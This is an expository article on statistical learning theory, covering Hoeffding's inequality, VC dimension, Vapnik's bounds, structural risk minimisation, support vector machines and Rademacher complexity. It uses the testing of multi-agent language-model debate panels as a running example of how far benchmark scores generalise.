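# Statistical learning theory and generalisation: from Vapnik's bounds to tests of multi-agent systems

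## The learning problem and what a test measures

Statistical learning theory is the branch of mathematics and computer science that studies how well performance on a sample of cases predicts performance on new cases. It began in the late 1960s. Its co-founder Vapnik writes in *An Overview of Statistical Learning Theory* (1999) that until the 1990s it was a purely theoretical study of how to estimate a function from data. It then led to support vector machines, a family of practical algorithms that became a standard tool for pattern recognition.

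The theory applies to anything that takes an input and returns an output that can be scored, such as a spam filter or a neural network. With some care, it also applies to a group of language models that debate a question and return one answer. People who build such groups test them on one set of questions, then use them on other questions, often with different models in the group. Whether the test result still holds is a question for learning theory, although the builders seldom describe it that way.

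### Distribution, loss and risk

Vapnik's model of learning has three components. A generator draws inputs independently from a fixed but unknown probability distribution. A supervisor returns the correct output for each input, possibly with some randomness. A learning machine has a set of functions, and the problem is to choose the one that best predicts the supervisor's output.

*Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification* (Langford, 2005) uses rain forecasting as an example. The input is a set of weather readings, such as barometric pressure and cloud cover, and the output is "rain" or "no rain". The distribution describes how often each combination of readings and outcome occurs. The sample is 100 days of records. A classifier is any function from readings to a forecast. Langford uses a very crude one that forecasts "no rain" every day and is wrong on 38 of the 100 days.

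A loss function scores a single forecast. The usual choice for classification is the 0–1 loss, which is 0 for a correct answer and 1 for a wrong one. The risk of a classifier $f$ is its average loss over the whole distribution,

$$R(f) = \mathbb{E}\,[\ell(f(X), Y)],$$

which for the 0–1 loss is simply the probability of an error on a new day. Nobody can compute this, because nobody knows the distribution. What one can compute is the empirical risk, the average loss on the $n$ cases in the sample:

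$$\hat R(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(f(X_i), Y_i).$$

In the example, $\hat R(f)$ is 0.38. The generalisation gap is $R(f) - \hat R(f)$, the definition Gorriz (2026) uses in *When Is Accuracy Evidence?*. If it rains on half of all days, $R(f)$ is 0.5 and the gap is 0.12.

When the gap between a classifier's error on the sample and its risk is small, the sample error is a good estimate of the risk, but the risk may still be high, as von Luxburg and Schölkopf (2008) point out in *Statistical Learning Theory*. For example, a forecaster who tosses a fair coin has a risk of 0.5 and will have an error close to 0.5 on any large sample, so the forecaster generalises very well even though the forecasts are useless.

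A more sensible procedure than forecasting "no rain" every day is to consider a set of rules, such as "forecast rain when the pressure is below $t$" for every possible $t$, and keep the rule with the fewest errors on the 100 recorded days. The set of rules is called the hypothesis class, and choosing the rule with the lowest empirical risk is called empirical risk minimisation.

Minimising empirical risk can go badly wrong if the class of classifiers is too rich. Von Luxburg and Schölkopf give an example where the inputs are numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the label is −1 below one half and +1 from there up. Their classifier stores the training examples, returns the stored label for any number among them, and outputs +1 for every other number. Its empirical risk is zero, but its true risk is one half, the same as guessing. Vapnik and Chervonenkis's theorems on uniform convergence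 deal with how rich a class can be before this happens, but one case doesn't require them.

### Testing one fixed system

Suppose we fix a rule before collecting the test cases. Each test case is then a toss of a biased coin that lands on "error" with probability equal to the risk, and the test estimates that probability from $n$ tosses, however complicated the rule is. The thesis *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) derives its guarantee for neural networks by fixing a classifier, noting that the classifier's errors on independent cases are independent, and only then substituting the trained network. The substitution is legitimate because the test data had no part in the training.

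The standard bound for this situation goes back to a 1963 paper by the statistician Wassily Hoeffding, later reprinted as *Probability Inequalities for sums of Bounded Random Variables* (1994). For losses between 0 and 1 and a fixed $f$, it is

$$P\big(|\hat R(f) - R(f)| \ge \varepsilon\big) \le 2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}.$$

To get a margin of error, set the right-hand side equal to the failure probability one will tolerate, $\delta$, and solve for $\varepsilon$:

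$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

For 400 independent questions and 95% confidence ($\delta = 0.05$), the margin is $\sqrt{\ln(40)/800} \approx 0.068$. A system that gets 80 of the 400 wrong has a measured error rate of 20% and, with 95% confidence, a true error rate between 13.2% and 26.8%. The 95% refers to the draw of the questions. If many people each drew their own 400, at least 95% of their intervals would contain the true rate, but any one interval may miss it. The margin shrinks only in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$. It is 0.136 with 100 questions and 0.034 with 1,600, and a margin of one percentage point takes about 18,400.

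These margins are wider than necessary, sometimes by a lot. In the rain example, Hoeffding's inequality puts the true error rate between 0.26 and 0.50 at 90% confidence, while Langford's exact calculation from the binomial distribution puts it between 0.30 and 0.47. The difference is largest when the error rate is near zero. If a system makes no errors on 400 questions, another of Langford's formulas, $\ln(1/\delta)/n$, caps its true error rate at 0.75% with 95% confidence. The one-sided version of Hoeffding's margin would only cap it at 6.1%. The familiar "plus or minus two standard errors" is too narrow here, since the interval has zero width when no errors are observed.

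All of this depends on two conditions. The first is that the cases are i.i.d. (independent and identically distributed), meaning that each is drawn separately from the same distribution. Langford calls this the "only unverifiable assumption" in the model, and notes that it holds only roughly even for rain, where the days need to be well apart. Von Luxburg and Schölkopf describe a worse case from drug discovery. Testing whether a compound is useful is expensive, so chemists choose carefully which ones to test. The labelled compounds are therefore not a random draw from all compounds, and adding more chosen in the same way would not fix this.

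The other condition is that nobody chose the system using the test cases. Langford describes a game in which a Learner must commit to a classifier before a Verifier draws the examples. Machine-learning benchmarks have the same structure. "Anything goes on the training set", according to the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *the emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, while the test set serves only to rank the results. A developer who tries twenty prompts on the same 400 questions and reports the best score has used the test cases to choose the system, so the margin of 0.068, which was valid for each prompt separately, isn't valid for the prompt with the best score.

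### A panel of agents as one system

In current usage, an agent is a program that acts in some environment. It is usually a language model with instructions and a memory. A persona is the part of the instructions that describes who the agent is or how it reasons. Several agents form a multi-agent system when they take one another's outputs as inputs.

The running example is a panel of three agents, such as the one in *Minority Sentinel* (2026). Its "Rigorous Auditor" checks every step and distrusts groupthink, its "Balanced Analyst" changes position only for substantive reasons, and its "Intuitive Challenger" looks for unconventional solutions but can give way to confident-sounding arguments. Each agent runs on a model from a different company. The panel in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) instead divides the work by task among an evidence reader, a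 skeptic, a verifier and a synthesizer, while *12 Angry AI Agents* (2026) models its panel on the jury in a film.

The discussion usually follows the scheme that Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025) formalise in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*. Each agent first answers the question alone and gives its reasoning. In each later round, every agent receives its own and the others' latest responses, then writes an updated response. The majority answer after the last round is the panel's answer.

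Wynn and colleagues write this whole procedure as a single function from questions to answers. However complex its internal workings, the panel is then one predictor with one 0–1 loss per question, and if it is fixed in advance, Hoeffding's inequality applies to it just as it does to "no rain". The panel must start afresh on each question, because if the agents remember earlier questions, their errors are no longer independent.

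The panel also needs to be tested as a whole rather than member by member. Wynn and colleagues took the majority vote of various groups of small models on CommonSenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge, and found that every group did worse after discussion than before it.

When answers are free text, someone also has to decide what counts as an error. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) describes a Microsoft system in which one model plays a panel of five doctors, including a "Dr. Challenger" who argues against the leading diagnosis. A second model grades each final diagnosis from 1 to 5, and a grade of 4 or more counts as correct. Physicians regraded 112 diagnoses and disagreed with the model's grading on whether five of them were correct. The loss therefore contains a little error, and a test measures the risk under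 the grader's loss, which may differ slightly from the loss a patient would care about.

### New runs, new settings and new populations

Suppose the three-agent panel has answered 400 questions and got 80 wrong. A setting is one combination of personas, partners and question. In "How will it do next time?", "next time" can mean another run of a setting already in the test, a new setting from the same population, or a setting from a different population.

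**New runs of the same setting.** Language models usually pick their words with some randomness, so the same panel can answer the same question differently on Tuesday. The effect is not small. According to *evalci* (2026), two tests of one and the same model sometimes give scores further apart than the published scores of two rival models. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, splits the variance of an average score into a part that comes from which questions happened to be in the test and a part that comes from run-to-run noise:

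$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\mu) = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(x) + \mathbb{E}[\sigma_i^2]}{n}.$$

Here $x$ is the expected score on a randomly drawn question and $\sigma_i^2$ is the variance of the score around that expected value on question $i$. Asking every question $K$ times divides the noise term by $K$ and leaves the other term unchanged. In Miller's worked example, where the chance of a correct answer is spread evenly from 0 to 1, asking twice removes a third of the total variance, asking four times removes half, and no amount of repetition removes more than two thirds. Repetition makes the estimated scores on these 400 questions more precise, but it gives no information about questions outside the set.

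**New settings from the same population.** Any conclusion about the 401st question requires treating the 400 as a random draw from a larger population, as Miller does explicitly. *New Report* (2026), from the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the fixed set of questions, from generalised accuracy, which is performance on the wider universe of similar questions. The intervals for generalised accuracy are wider, and two models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalised accuracy.

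Here $n$ must count independent draws. *GYROval* (2026) uses the statistical term pseudoreplication for the mistake of pooling repeated measurements of one unit as if they were independent. If the panel answered 40 questions ten times each, there are 400 answers but only 40 independent draws. Averaging the ten runs of each question gives 40 numbers between 0 and 1. Hoeffding's margin for 40 draws is 0.21, about three times the 0.068 obtained by treating all 400 answers as independent. Related questions also can't be treated as independent. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages, and when Miller accounted for this grouping, the standard error was three times as large.

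This limitation matters most for personas. In the running example all 400 questions went to the same trio, so the margin of 0.068 holds for new questions put to the Auditor, the Analyst and the Challenger, but the sample size for new personas is one. To cover both, an evaluator could define a long list of personas and a large pool of questions in advance, then draw a fresh trio for each of the 400 questions. The same margin would then hold for the average over new trios and new questions together. If 20 trios answered 20 questions each, there would be only 20 independent draws, one per trio, and the guaranteed margin would be 0.30.

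**Settings from a different population.** The standard theory assumes that the distribution stays fixed, as von Luxburg and Schölkopf stress. If we move the panel from school mathematics to medicine, or replace its personas with ones that another team wrote in another style, Hoeffding's inequality gives no bound on the new error rate. A panel could answer every question from one population correctly and every question from the other incorrectly. Theorems for changed populations exist, but they need extra assumptions about how the two populations are related.

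It is not always obvious which of these situations applies. Nori and colleagues built their benchmark from 304 consecutive cases in the *New England Journal of Medicine* and kept the 56 most recent ones out of development. They chose by date partly because many of those cases appeared after the models' training data ended, so the models could not have memorised them. This protects well against choosing the system using the test cases. But the 56 are not a random draw from the 304, so if recent cases differ in kind from older ones, the held-out score reflects that difference too. Even a random sample of 56 cases would leave a margin of 0.18. The journal's cases are also diagnostic puzzles, so patients in an ordinary waiting room belong to a different population.

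## Vapnik and Chervonenkis's theorems on uniform convergence

Hoeffding's inequality holds for a predictor chosen before the cases are drawn. In learning, the same cases are usually used both to choose the predictor and to score it, which makes the chosen predictor's score too good. The size of this error depends on how many different predictors there were to choose from. Vapnik and Chervonenkis found a way to count them that also works when there are infinitely many.

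### Choosing among finitely many candidates

Suppose 1,000 forecasters answer the same 400 yes/no questions by tossing fair coins. Each has a risk of 0.5 and will get about 200 answers wrong, give or take ten. The luckiest will usually get only about 168 wrong, an error rate of 42%. Hoeffding's margin of 0.068 then gives an interval from 35% to 49%, which excludes the forecaster's true error rate of 50%. The interval fails because we chose the forecaster after seeing the results on these 400 questions, and the same forecaster would still be expected to get half of the next 400 wrong.

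To get a margin that survives the selection, we ask that it hold for all the candidates at once. The probability that at least one of several things goes wrong is at most the sum of their separate probabilities. For one candidate, Hoeffding's inequality limits the probability of a gap of $\varepsilon$ or more to $2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$, so for $N$ candidates

$$P\Big(\max_{f}|\hat R(f)-R(f)|\ge\varepsilon\Big)\le 2N e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}.$$

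Setting the right-hand side equal to $\delta$ and solving for $\varepsilon$ gives

$$\varepsilon=\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2N/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

With 1,000 candidates, 400 questions and 95% confidence, the margin is $\sqrt{\ln(40{,}000)/800}\approx 0.115$. The lucky forecaster's interval now runs from 30% to 54% and contains the true value.

A developer of the three-agent panel could easily reach this number of candidates. Ten possible personas for each of the three seats make 1,000 different trios. If the developer tests all of them on the same 400 questions and keeps the best, the margin for the winning trio is 0.115 instead of 0.068. The margin grows slowly with $N$ because $N$ enters only through its logarithm. It is 0.091 for twenty prompts and 0.148 for a million.

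The same argument shows that the winner is nearly as good as the best candidate, the one with the lowest risk in the class. The winner's risk is at most its empirical risk plus $\varepsilon$. Its empirical risk is no higher than the best candidate's empirical risk, which is at most the best candidate's risk plus $\varepsilon$. The winner's risk therefore exceeds the lowest risk in the class by at most $2\varepsilon$.

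Here $N$ must include every candidate the developer might have chosen. If the developer writes a second prompt after reading the first prompt's mistakes, $N$ must include every second prompt they might have written, whatever those mistakes had been. Even after a search over 1,000 trios, the interval covers only new questions, not new personas.

Adding up the failure probabilities makes the bound looser than necessary when candidates resemble one another. Two trios whose instructions differ by one adjective will make nearly the same mistakes, but the sum includes both of their failure probabilities in full. For an infinite class, the sum is infinite and the bound is useless.

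### From infinitely many rules to finitely many labellings

The rule "forecast rain when the pressure is below $t$" has a different version for every number $t$, but most of these versions make the same forecasts as others on 100 days of records. If we sort the 100 pressures, $t$ can fall below all of them, above all of them or in one of the 99 gaps between them, so the infinitely many versions produce at most 101 different lists of forecasts.

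Vapnik and Chervonenkis (1971) turned this observation into a general theorem in *On the Uniform Convergence of Relative Frequencies of Events to Their Probabilities*. They had a draft of the results in July 1966 and announced them in a three-page paper in 1968. Learning machines were a popular subject at their institute in Moscow, and Bottou (2013) points out in *In hindsight* that they already gave the construction of learning algorithms as the reason for wanting such a theorem in the 1968 introduction.

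Their growth function $m(r)$ is the largest number of different labellings that a class can give to $r$ points. For the pressure rules, $m(r)=r+1$. A class that can pick out any open subset of an interval can label $r$ distinct points in every possible way, so its growth function is the maximum, $m(r)=2^r$.

The number 101 cannot simply replace $N$ in the finite-class bound, because two thresholds that agree on all 100 recorded days can disagree on other days, so their risks may differ. The groups of agreeing rules also depend on which days were sampled. The proof deals with both problems by using a second, imaginary sample of $n$ cases, which later writers call the ghost sample.

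Suppose some rule's empirical risk on the real sample differs from its risk by more than $\varepsilon$. The choice of this rule did not depend on the ghost sample, so its error rate there is an unbiased estimate of its risk. If $n\ge 2/\varepsilon^2$, this estimate lies within $\varepsilon/2$ of the risk with probability at least one half. When it does, the rule's error rates on the two samples differ by at least $\varepsilon/2$. So the probability that any rule has a gap above $\varepsilon$ is at most twice the probability that some rule's two error rates differ by at least $\varepsilon/2$. This second event does not involve the unknown risk. It depends only on the $2n$ cases in the two samples, on which the class can produce at most $m(2n)$ different patterns of right and wrong answers.

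It remains to deal with one such pattern. Independent draws from the same distribution can come in any order with equal probability, so we may treat the $2n$ cases as a shuffled pack of cards that we deal into two halves. Some of the cards carry a mistake. A deal that puts far more of the mistakes into one half than into the other is rare, and Vapnik and Chervonenkis show that a difference in error rates of $\varepsilon/2$ or more has probability at most $2e^{-\varepsilon^2 n/8}$. Adding this up over the $m(2n)$ patterns and doubling the result gives

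$$P\Big(\sup_{f}|\hat R(f)-R(f)|>\varepsilon\Big)\le 4\,m(2n)\,e^{-\varepsilon^2 n/8}.$$

This is the finite-class argument with the number of patterns in place of the number of rules. A class has uniform convergence when the empirical risks of all its members approach their risks simultaneously. For the pressure rules, $m(2n)$ is $2n+1$, which grows more slowly than the exponential factor shrinks, so the right-hand side tends to zero as $n$ increases. For a class with $m(2n)=2^{2n}$, the right-hand side grows without limit.

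### Shattering and the VC dimension

A class shatters a set of points if it can label them in all possible ways. The VC dimension $h$ is the size of the largest set that the class shatters. If there is no largest set, the VC dimension is infinite.

A straight line in a plane can serve as a rule that labels every point on one side "rain" and every point on the other side "no rain". Three points at the corners of a triangle have eight possible labellings, and for each labelling there is a line that produces it. Any four points have at least one labelling that no line produces. If they are the corners of a convex quadrilateral, no line separates one pair of opposite corners from the other pair. If one point lies inside the triangle formed by the other three, no line separates it from them. Lines in the plane therefore have VC dimension 3. They cannot shatter three points in a row, but the definition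 requires only one shattered set of that size. In a space with $d$ coordinates, linear rules have VC dimension $d+1$.

For linear rules the VC dimension equals the number of adjustable parameters, but for other rules it can be much larger. *The Nature of Statistical Learning Theory* (Vapnik, 1999) gives an example with a single parameter $a$, in which the rule labels a number $x$ positive when $\sin(ax)$ is positive. A suitably large $a$ makes the wave oscillate fast enough to produce any desired labelling of the first $n$ points in the sequence 0.1, 0.01, 0.001 and so on. This holds for every $n$, so the class has infinite VC dimension.

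A finite VC dimension has a strong effect on the growth function. According to the Sauer–Shelah lemma, a class of VC dimension $h$ satisfies

$$m(r)\le\sum_{i=0}^{h}\binom{r}{i}\le\Big(\frac{er}{h}\Big)^h\qquad(r\ge h).$$

The number of labellings doubles with each extra point as long as $r$ is no larger than $h$. Beyond $h$ it grows only like a power of $r$, and no intermediate rate of growth is possible. For lines in the plane and 100 points, the lemma allows at most 166,751 of the roughly $10^{30}$ conceivable labellings.

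The proof is by induction on $r$, comparing the labellings of $r$ points with those of the first $r-1$. Some labellings of the $r-1$ points extend in two ways, with the last point positive or negative, and the others extend in only one. The number of labellings of $r$ points is therefore the number for $r-1$ points plus the number that extend both ways. The labellings that extend both ways can't shatter any $h$ of the $r-1$ points, because the class would then shatter $h+1$ points, those $h$ and the last one. So their number obeys the bound for $r-1$ points with $h-1$ in place of $h$. Adding the two bounds using Pascal's rule gives the sum in the lemma.

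The 1968 paper stated a version of this result without proof, and the 1971 paper proved it with a sum one term longer than necessary. Sauer published the sharp version in 1972. Sauer told Bottou that Paul Erdős had raised the question on a visit to Calgary, but Sauer no longer remembered where Erdős had said it came from. Sauer had also heard that Perles once proved the result at Shelah's request, that both then forgot about it, and that Shelah asked again. Bottou suspects that the question spread from the 1968 paper, though this is hard to establish.

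### Vapnik's bound

Putting the lemma into the theorem gives a margin that one can calculate. In the form found in Vapnik's book, with probability at least $1-\delta$ every rule in the class satisfies

$$R(f)\le\hat R(f)+\sqrt{\frac{h\big(\ln(2n/h)+1\big)+\ln(4/\delta)}{n}}.$$

A weather rule might multiply each of ten readings by a weight, add the results and forecast rain when the total passes a threshold. The ten weights and the threshold are free, so $h=11$. With 1,000 days of records and 95% confidence, the numerator is $11\times 6.20+4.38\approx 72.6$ and the margin is $\sqrt{0.0726}\approx 0.27$. With 10,000 days, the margin is 0.10. If the best rule gets 15% of 1,000 days wrong, its true error rate is at most 42%, compared with 50% for a coin toss. Hoeffding's margins for a single rule fixed in advance are 0.043 and 0.014, so the freedom to choose the weights and threshold makes the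 margin six or seven times as wide.

The margin depends mostly on the ratio of $n$ to $h$. For the 100 days in the original rain example, it would be 0.69. When there are fewer than about 2.7 cases per unit of VC dimension, the margin exceeds 1 and the bound is vacuous, as it is for neural networks with far more parameters than training cases.

The margin is wide partly because of the method of proof. The factor $1/8$ in the exponent of the 1971 theorem would give a margin of 0.76 instead of 0.27 in the weather example. According to Vapnik, the factor rose to $1/4$ in 1979 and to 1 in 1991, when Bottou showed him a proof. The best possible factor is 2, which Kolmogorov and Smirnov had found in 1933 for one special case, the frequencies of the events "the reading is below $t$" for all $t$ at once. For 100 readings their formula gives a margin of about 0.14, the same as Hoeffding's for a single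 event, while the general bound with $h=1$ gives 0.33. Covering all the events in this class at once therefore barely widens the margin, but a bound that has to hold for every class of the same dimension can't reflect that.

Vapnik also gives a second version of the bound for rules that make few mistakes. Error rates near one half fluctuate the most, so a margin that is valid for the worst rule in the class is too wide for a good one. When the chosen rule makes no errors on the sample, the second version caps its risk at four times the fraction under the square root in the first. In the weather example with 10,000 days, the cap is 3.9% instead of 9.9%. With 1,000 days it is 29%, slightly worse than the first version. For large samples, the margin shrinks roughly like $h/n$ for a rule without errors and like $\sqrt{h/n}$ otherwise.

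### What a finite VC dimension is necessary for

A finite VC dimension is sufficient for uniform convergence, and it is also necessary if the convergence is to hold for every distribution. Empirical risk minimisation uses only the rule with the lowest empirical risk, so whether it needs uniform convergence was a separate question, which stayed open for about twenty years. In 1989 Vapnik and Chervonenkis answered it with what Vapnik calls the key theorem of learning theory. Empirical risk minimisation is consistent if and only if the empirical risks converge uniformly in one direction. Consistency means that the risk of the chosen rule approaches the lowest risk in the class as the sample grows, and one-sided convergence means that no rule keeps looking much better on the sample than it is. The definition of consistency excludes trivial cases, such as a class with one rule that beats all the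 others on every input. Because one badly misleading rule can make the method fail, any analysis of it has to be a worst-case analysis.

Uniform convergence requires a finite VC dimension when the distribution could be anything, but a weaker condition is enough for a single known distribution. Let $H(n)$ be the average, over samples of size $n$, of the logarithm of the number of labellings the class can give to the sample. Two-sided uniform convergence holds if and only if $H(n)/n$ tends to zero. For example, the class of all open sets has infinite VC dimension, but if only ten different values ever occur, it can produce at most $2^{10}$ labellings, so uniform convergence holds.

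Work in computer science led to the same condition. In 1984 Leslie Valiant proposed what is now called PAC learning, for "probably approximately correct". A class is PAC learnable if some algorithm can, for every $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$, use a finite number of cases to find a rule that has risk at most $\varepsilon$ with probability at least $1-\delta$. The number may depend on $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ but not on the distribution. The original model assumes that some rule in the class has zero risk. The later "agnostic" version drops this assumption and asks for a risk within $\varepsilon$ of the best in the class. Valiant also wanted the algorithm to run in reasonable time, which the VC dimension does not measure.

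Blumer, Ehrenfeucht, Haussler and Warmuth connected the two lines of work in 1989. They proved that, leaving computing time aside, a class is PAC learnable if and only if its VC dimension is finite, and that empirical risk minimisation is then enough to learn it.

The "only if" half follows from a version of the no-free-lunch theorem. Suppose $2n$ inputs are equally likely and a coin toss determines the label of each. A learner that sees $n$ cases has seen at most half of the inputs. It can only guess the other labels and is wrong half the time, so its average error over all labellings is at least one quarter. For every learner, some labelling must therefore give an expected error of at least one quarter, even though a perfect rule exists for that labelling. A class with infinite VC dimension shatters some set of $2n$ points for every $n$ and so contains all of these labellings, which means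 that no amount of data can guarantee a small error. Learning therefore requires ruling out some possibilities in advance, and choosing a hypothesis class is one way to do so.

A finite dimension also limits how fast anyone can learn. Mathiasen, Qian and Zhivotovskiy (2026), in *An Optimal Agnostic PAC Algorithm*, state the lower bound, which goes back to Devroye, Györfi and Lugosi. Write $R^*$ for the lowest risk in the class. Whatever the learner, there are a class of VC dimension $h$ and a distribution for which, with probability at least $\delta$, the learner's risk is at least

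$$R^*+c\left(\sqrt{\frac{R^*\,(h+\ln(1/\delta))}{n}}+\frac{h+\ln(1/\delta)}{n}\right),$$

where $c$ is a fixed constant. If $R^*$ is well above zero, the excess over the best rule is of order $\sqrt{h/n}$. If a perfect rule exists, it is of order $h/n$. Vapnik's bounds have the same form apart from a logarithm, so better mathematics can't improve them by much unless it uses more information about the problem.

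Whether the logarithm is necessary depends on the learner. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity of Deterministic Agnostic PAC Learning* (2026) traces the history. When no rule in the class is perfect, a sharper analysis removes the logarithm for empirical risk minimisation. When a perfect rule exists, the logarithm is unavoidable for any learner that must return a member of the class, but Hanneke showed in 2016 that learners without this restriction can do better. One of the simplest such learners takes a majority vote of three classifiers that each fit the data. Between these two cases, empirical risk minimisation still misses the lower bound by a logarithmic factor, and Mathiasen and colleagues constructed the first learner that matches the bound across the whole range.

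"Matches" here means up to a constant, which is $2\cdot 10^8$ in their theorem. For the weather rule, even if some choice of weights is perfect, the theorem's bound would drop below 100% only after about 3.6 billion days. The new theorem establishes how the necessary amount of data grows with $h$, but Vapnik's older bound is the one to use for an actual sample.

### Assumptions

All these theorems require i.i.d. cases. In a review of Vapnik's book, the statistician Cosma Shalizi calls this assumption "key to the whole exercise" and complains that Vapnik doesn't discuss what to do when it fails. Without independence, the ghost sample in the proof may not give a reliable estimate of the winner's risk, and if the distribution drifts between the first case and the last, the shuffled-cards argument fails. The theorems allow any distribution, as long as future cases come from it too.

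The class must also be fixed before the data arrive. For a panel of agents, it would have to include every combination of model, persona and discussion rule that the developer might end up using, and nobody lists these in advance. In practice the class is poorly defined and its VC dimension is unknown, so the only safe course is to test the finished panel on fresh questions and apply Hoeffding's inequality.

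The VC dimension applies to yes/no labels. When a predictor chooses among more than two answers, the DS dimension of Daniely and Shalev-Shwartz governs the number of cases a learner needs. *The Optimal Sample Complexity of Learning Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought* (2026) uses it for models that write out their reasoning step by step. To bound only the gap, one can still score each answer as right or wrong and apply the VC dimension to the resulting patterns. The loss also needs an upper limit. Vapnik notes that without one, no bound is possible unless there is further information about how often very large losses occur.

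The 1971 proof also makes a technical assumption that the largest gap over the whole class has a well-defined probability. The assumption can fail for some unusual infinite classes, but this makes no practical difference for classes that a computer can represent. *Null Measurability at the Symmetrization Interface in VC Learning* (2026) examines the assumption at the ghost-sample step, with proofs verified by the proof checker Lean.

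The theorems don't guarantee that a class contains a good rule. A larger class may contain a better one, but the theorems then allow a wider margin between a rule's error on the training examples and its true error.

### Structural risk minimisation

In 1974, Vapnik and Chervonenkis proposed structural risk minimisation as a way to make this trade-off. Before seeing the data, one arranges the rules in nested classes of increasing VC dimension. One then finds the rule with the lowest empirical risk in each class, adds the class's margin to that risk, and keeps the rule with the smallest sum.

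Suppose the weather records cover 1,000 days and the classes use two, ten and fifty readings. The error rates below are invented, but the margins come from Vapnik's bound.

| Readings | VC dimension | Error on the sample | Margin | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.46 |
| 10 | 11 | 0.15 | 0.27 | 0.42 |
| 50 | 51 | 0.05 | 0.49 | 0.54 |

Empirical risk minimisation would choose the fifty-reading rule because it has the fewest errors, whereas structural risk minimisation chooses the ten-reading rule. For all three margins to hold at once, each should use a third of $\delta$, but this widens them by less than 0.004. Structural risk minimisation matters most for small samples, by which Vapnik means fewer than about 20 cases per unit of VC dimension. Only the last row of the table meets this definition. With much more data, the margins become small and the two methods agree.

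An early application was recognising handwritten and printed digits from US mail. Vapnik's *Principles of Risk Minimization for Learning Theory* compares several ways of training a neural network on 9,709 digits, each tested on another 2,007. Plain empirical risk minimisation gave an error rate of 5.1%. Two methods that restrict the network, one by penalising large weights and the other by smoothing the images, gave 4.1% and 3.95%. A method that fits a separate rule around each input reached 3.3%, against about 2.5% for people. The difference between 4.1% and 3.95% is three digits and could easily be chance. The drop from 5.1% to 3.3%, about 36 digits, is less likely to be. The experiment shows only that restricting the class helped. The theory did not predict these error rates, and its margins for networks of this kind would have been far larger.

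### Margins and support vector machines

Counting readings is a crude way to order linear rules. A better one uses the distance between the separating line, or its equivalent in higher dimensions, and the nearest data point. This distance is also called the margin, although it has nothing to do with the margin of error. Suppose all points lie within a ball of radius $\rho$, and we consider only linear rules that keep a distance of at least $\Delta$ from every point. Vapnik's theorem is that in a space of $d$ dimensions their VC dimension satisfies

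$$h\le\min\left(\frac{\rho^2}{\Delta^2},\,d\right)+1.$$

With $\rho=1$ and $\Delta=0.1$, the VC dimension is at most 101, whether the space has a thousand dimensions or a billion. Intuitively, a thick slab can separate points in fewer ways than a thin line can. It therefore makes sense to choose the linear rule with the widest margin among those that separate the training data without error.

This made very high-dimensional spaces usable. If a straight line can't separate the data, one can compute new quantities from the inputs, such as their products, and look for a linear rule in the larger space. For products of up to five out of 200 inputs, this space has billions of dimensions. In 1992 Boser, Guyon and Vapnik noticed that the calculation needs only the inner products of pairs of points in this space, not their individual coordinates. For products of up to $p$ inputs, one can use $(x\cdot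 x'+1)^p$, which takes about 200 multiplications for the inner product and a few more for the power. The resulting method is called the support vector machine, after the training points that lie exactly at the edge of the margin. These support vectors alone determine the rule.

Vapnik mentions a machine that works in a space of $10^{13}$ dimensions with an estimated VC dimension of only about 1,000. Even so, with 10,000 training cases, Vapnik's bound would allow the true error rate to exceed the training error rate by up to 0.63. The estimate is more useful for comparing machines, for instance when choosing the power $p$, than for guaranteeing an error rate.

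The argument also has a gap, because the theorems require a class that is fixed before the data arrive, and nobody knows the width of the margin until they have seen the data. If the class is everything the machine could have produced, its VC dimension can be very large or even infinite, as Burges points out in *A Tutorial on Support Vector Machines for Pattern Recognition*, and the original bound then gives no guarantee. Evgeniou and Pontil (1999), in *A note on the generalization performance of kernel classifiers with margin*, are among those who closed this gap. They replaced the VC dimension with a version that counts a labelling only if the class can achieve it by a given margin, and used it to derive bounds for support vector machines.

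Another bound does not depend on dimension. If we remove a training point that is not a support vector and train again, we get the same rule, which still classifies the removed point correctly. The removed point serves as a new case, and only support vectors can cause errors when removed. For separable data, the expected error rate is therefore at most the expected fraction of training points that are support vectors. In Vapnik's experiments that fraction was between 3% and 5%. The bound applies to the average over many training sets, so it is weaker than a guarantee for one particular machine, but it gives error rates of a realistic size.

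## Bounds based on the data, the algorithm or the length of a description

Vapnik's bound uses only the sample size and the VC dimension of the class, so it gives the same margin for an easy distribution as for the hardest one, however the algorithm picks a rule from the class. Later bounds use more information about the problem and can be much tighter when that information is favourable.

### Rademacher complexity

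We can test how easily a class of rules fits noise by keeping the inputs, replacing their labels with coin tosses, and finding the rule in the class that agrees with the most tosses. If even that rule agrees with little more than half of them, a low error rate on the real labels is unlikely to be luck.

Let $\sigma_1,\dots,\sigma_n$ be the tosses, each $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, and let the rules also output $+1$ or $-1$. The Rademacher complexity of the class is

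$$\mathfrak{R}_n=\mathbb{E}\left[\max_f\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\sigma_i f(X_i)\right].$$

A rule that agrees with half of the tosses scores 0, one that agrees with 60% scores 0.2, and one that agrees with all of them scores 1. Bartlett and Mendelson (2002), in *Rademacher and Gaussian Complexities*, define it with an extra factor of 2 and an absolute value, but the resulting bound has the same form. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every rule in the class satisfies

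$$R(f)\le\hat R(f)+\mathfrak{R}_n+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

The proof uses McDiarmid's generalisation of Hoeffding's inequality. If changing any one of $n$ independent inputs changes a quantity by at most $c$, the quantity exceeds its average by $\varepsilon$ or more with probability at most $e^{-2\varepsilon^2/(nc^2)}$. Changing one case changes the largest gap in the class by at most $1/n$, so the largest gap is unlikely to be far above its average. This gives the last term of the bound.

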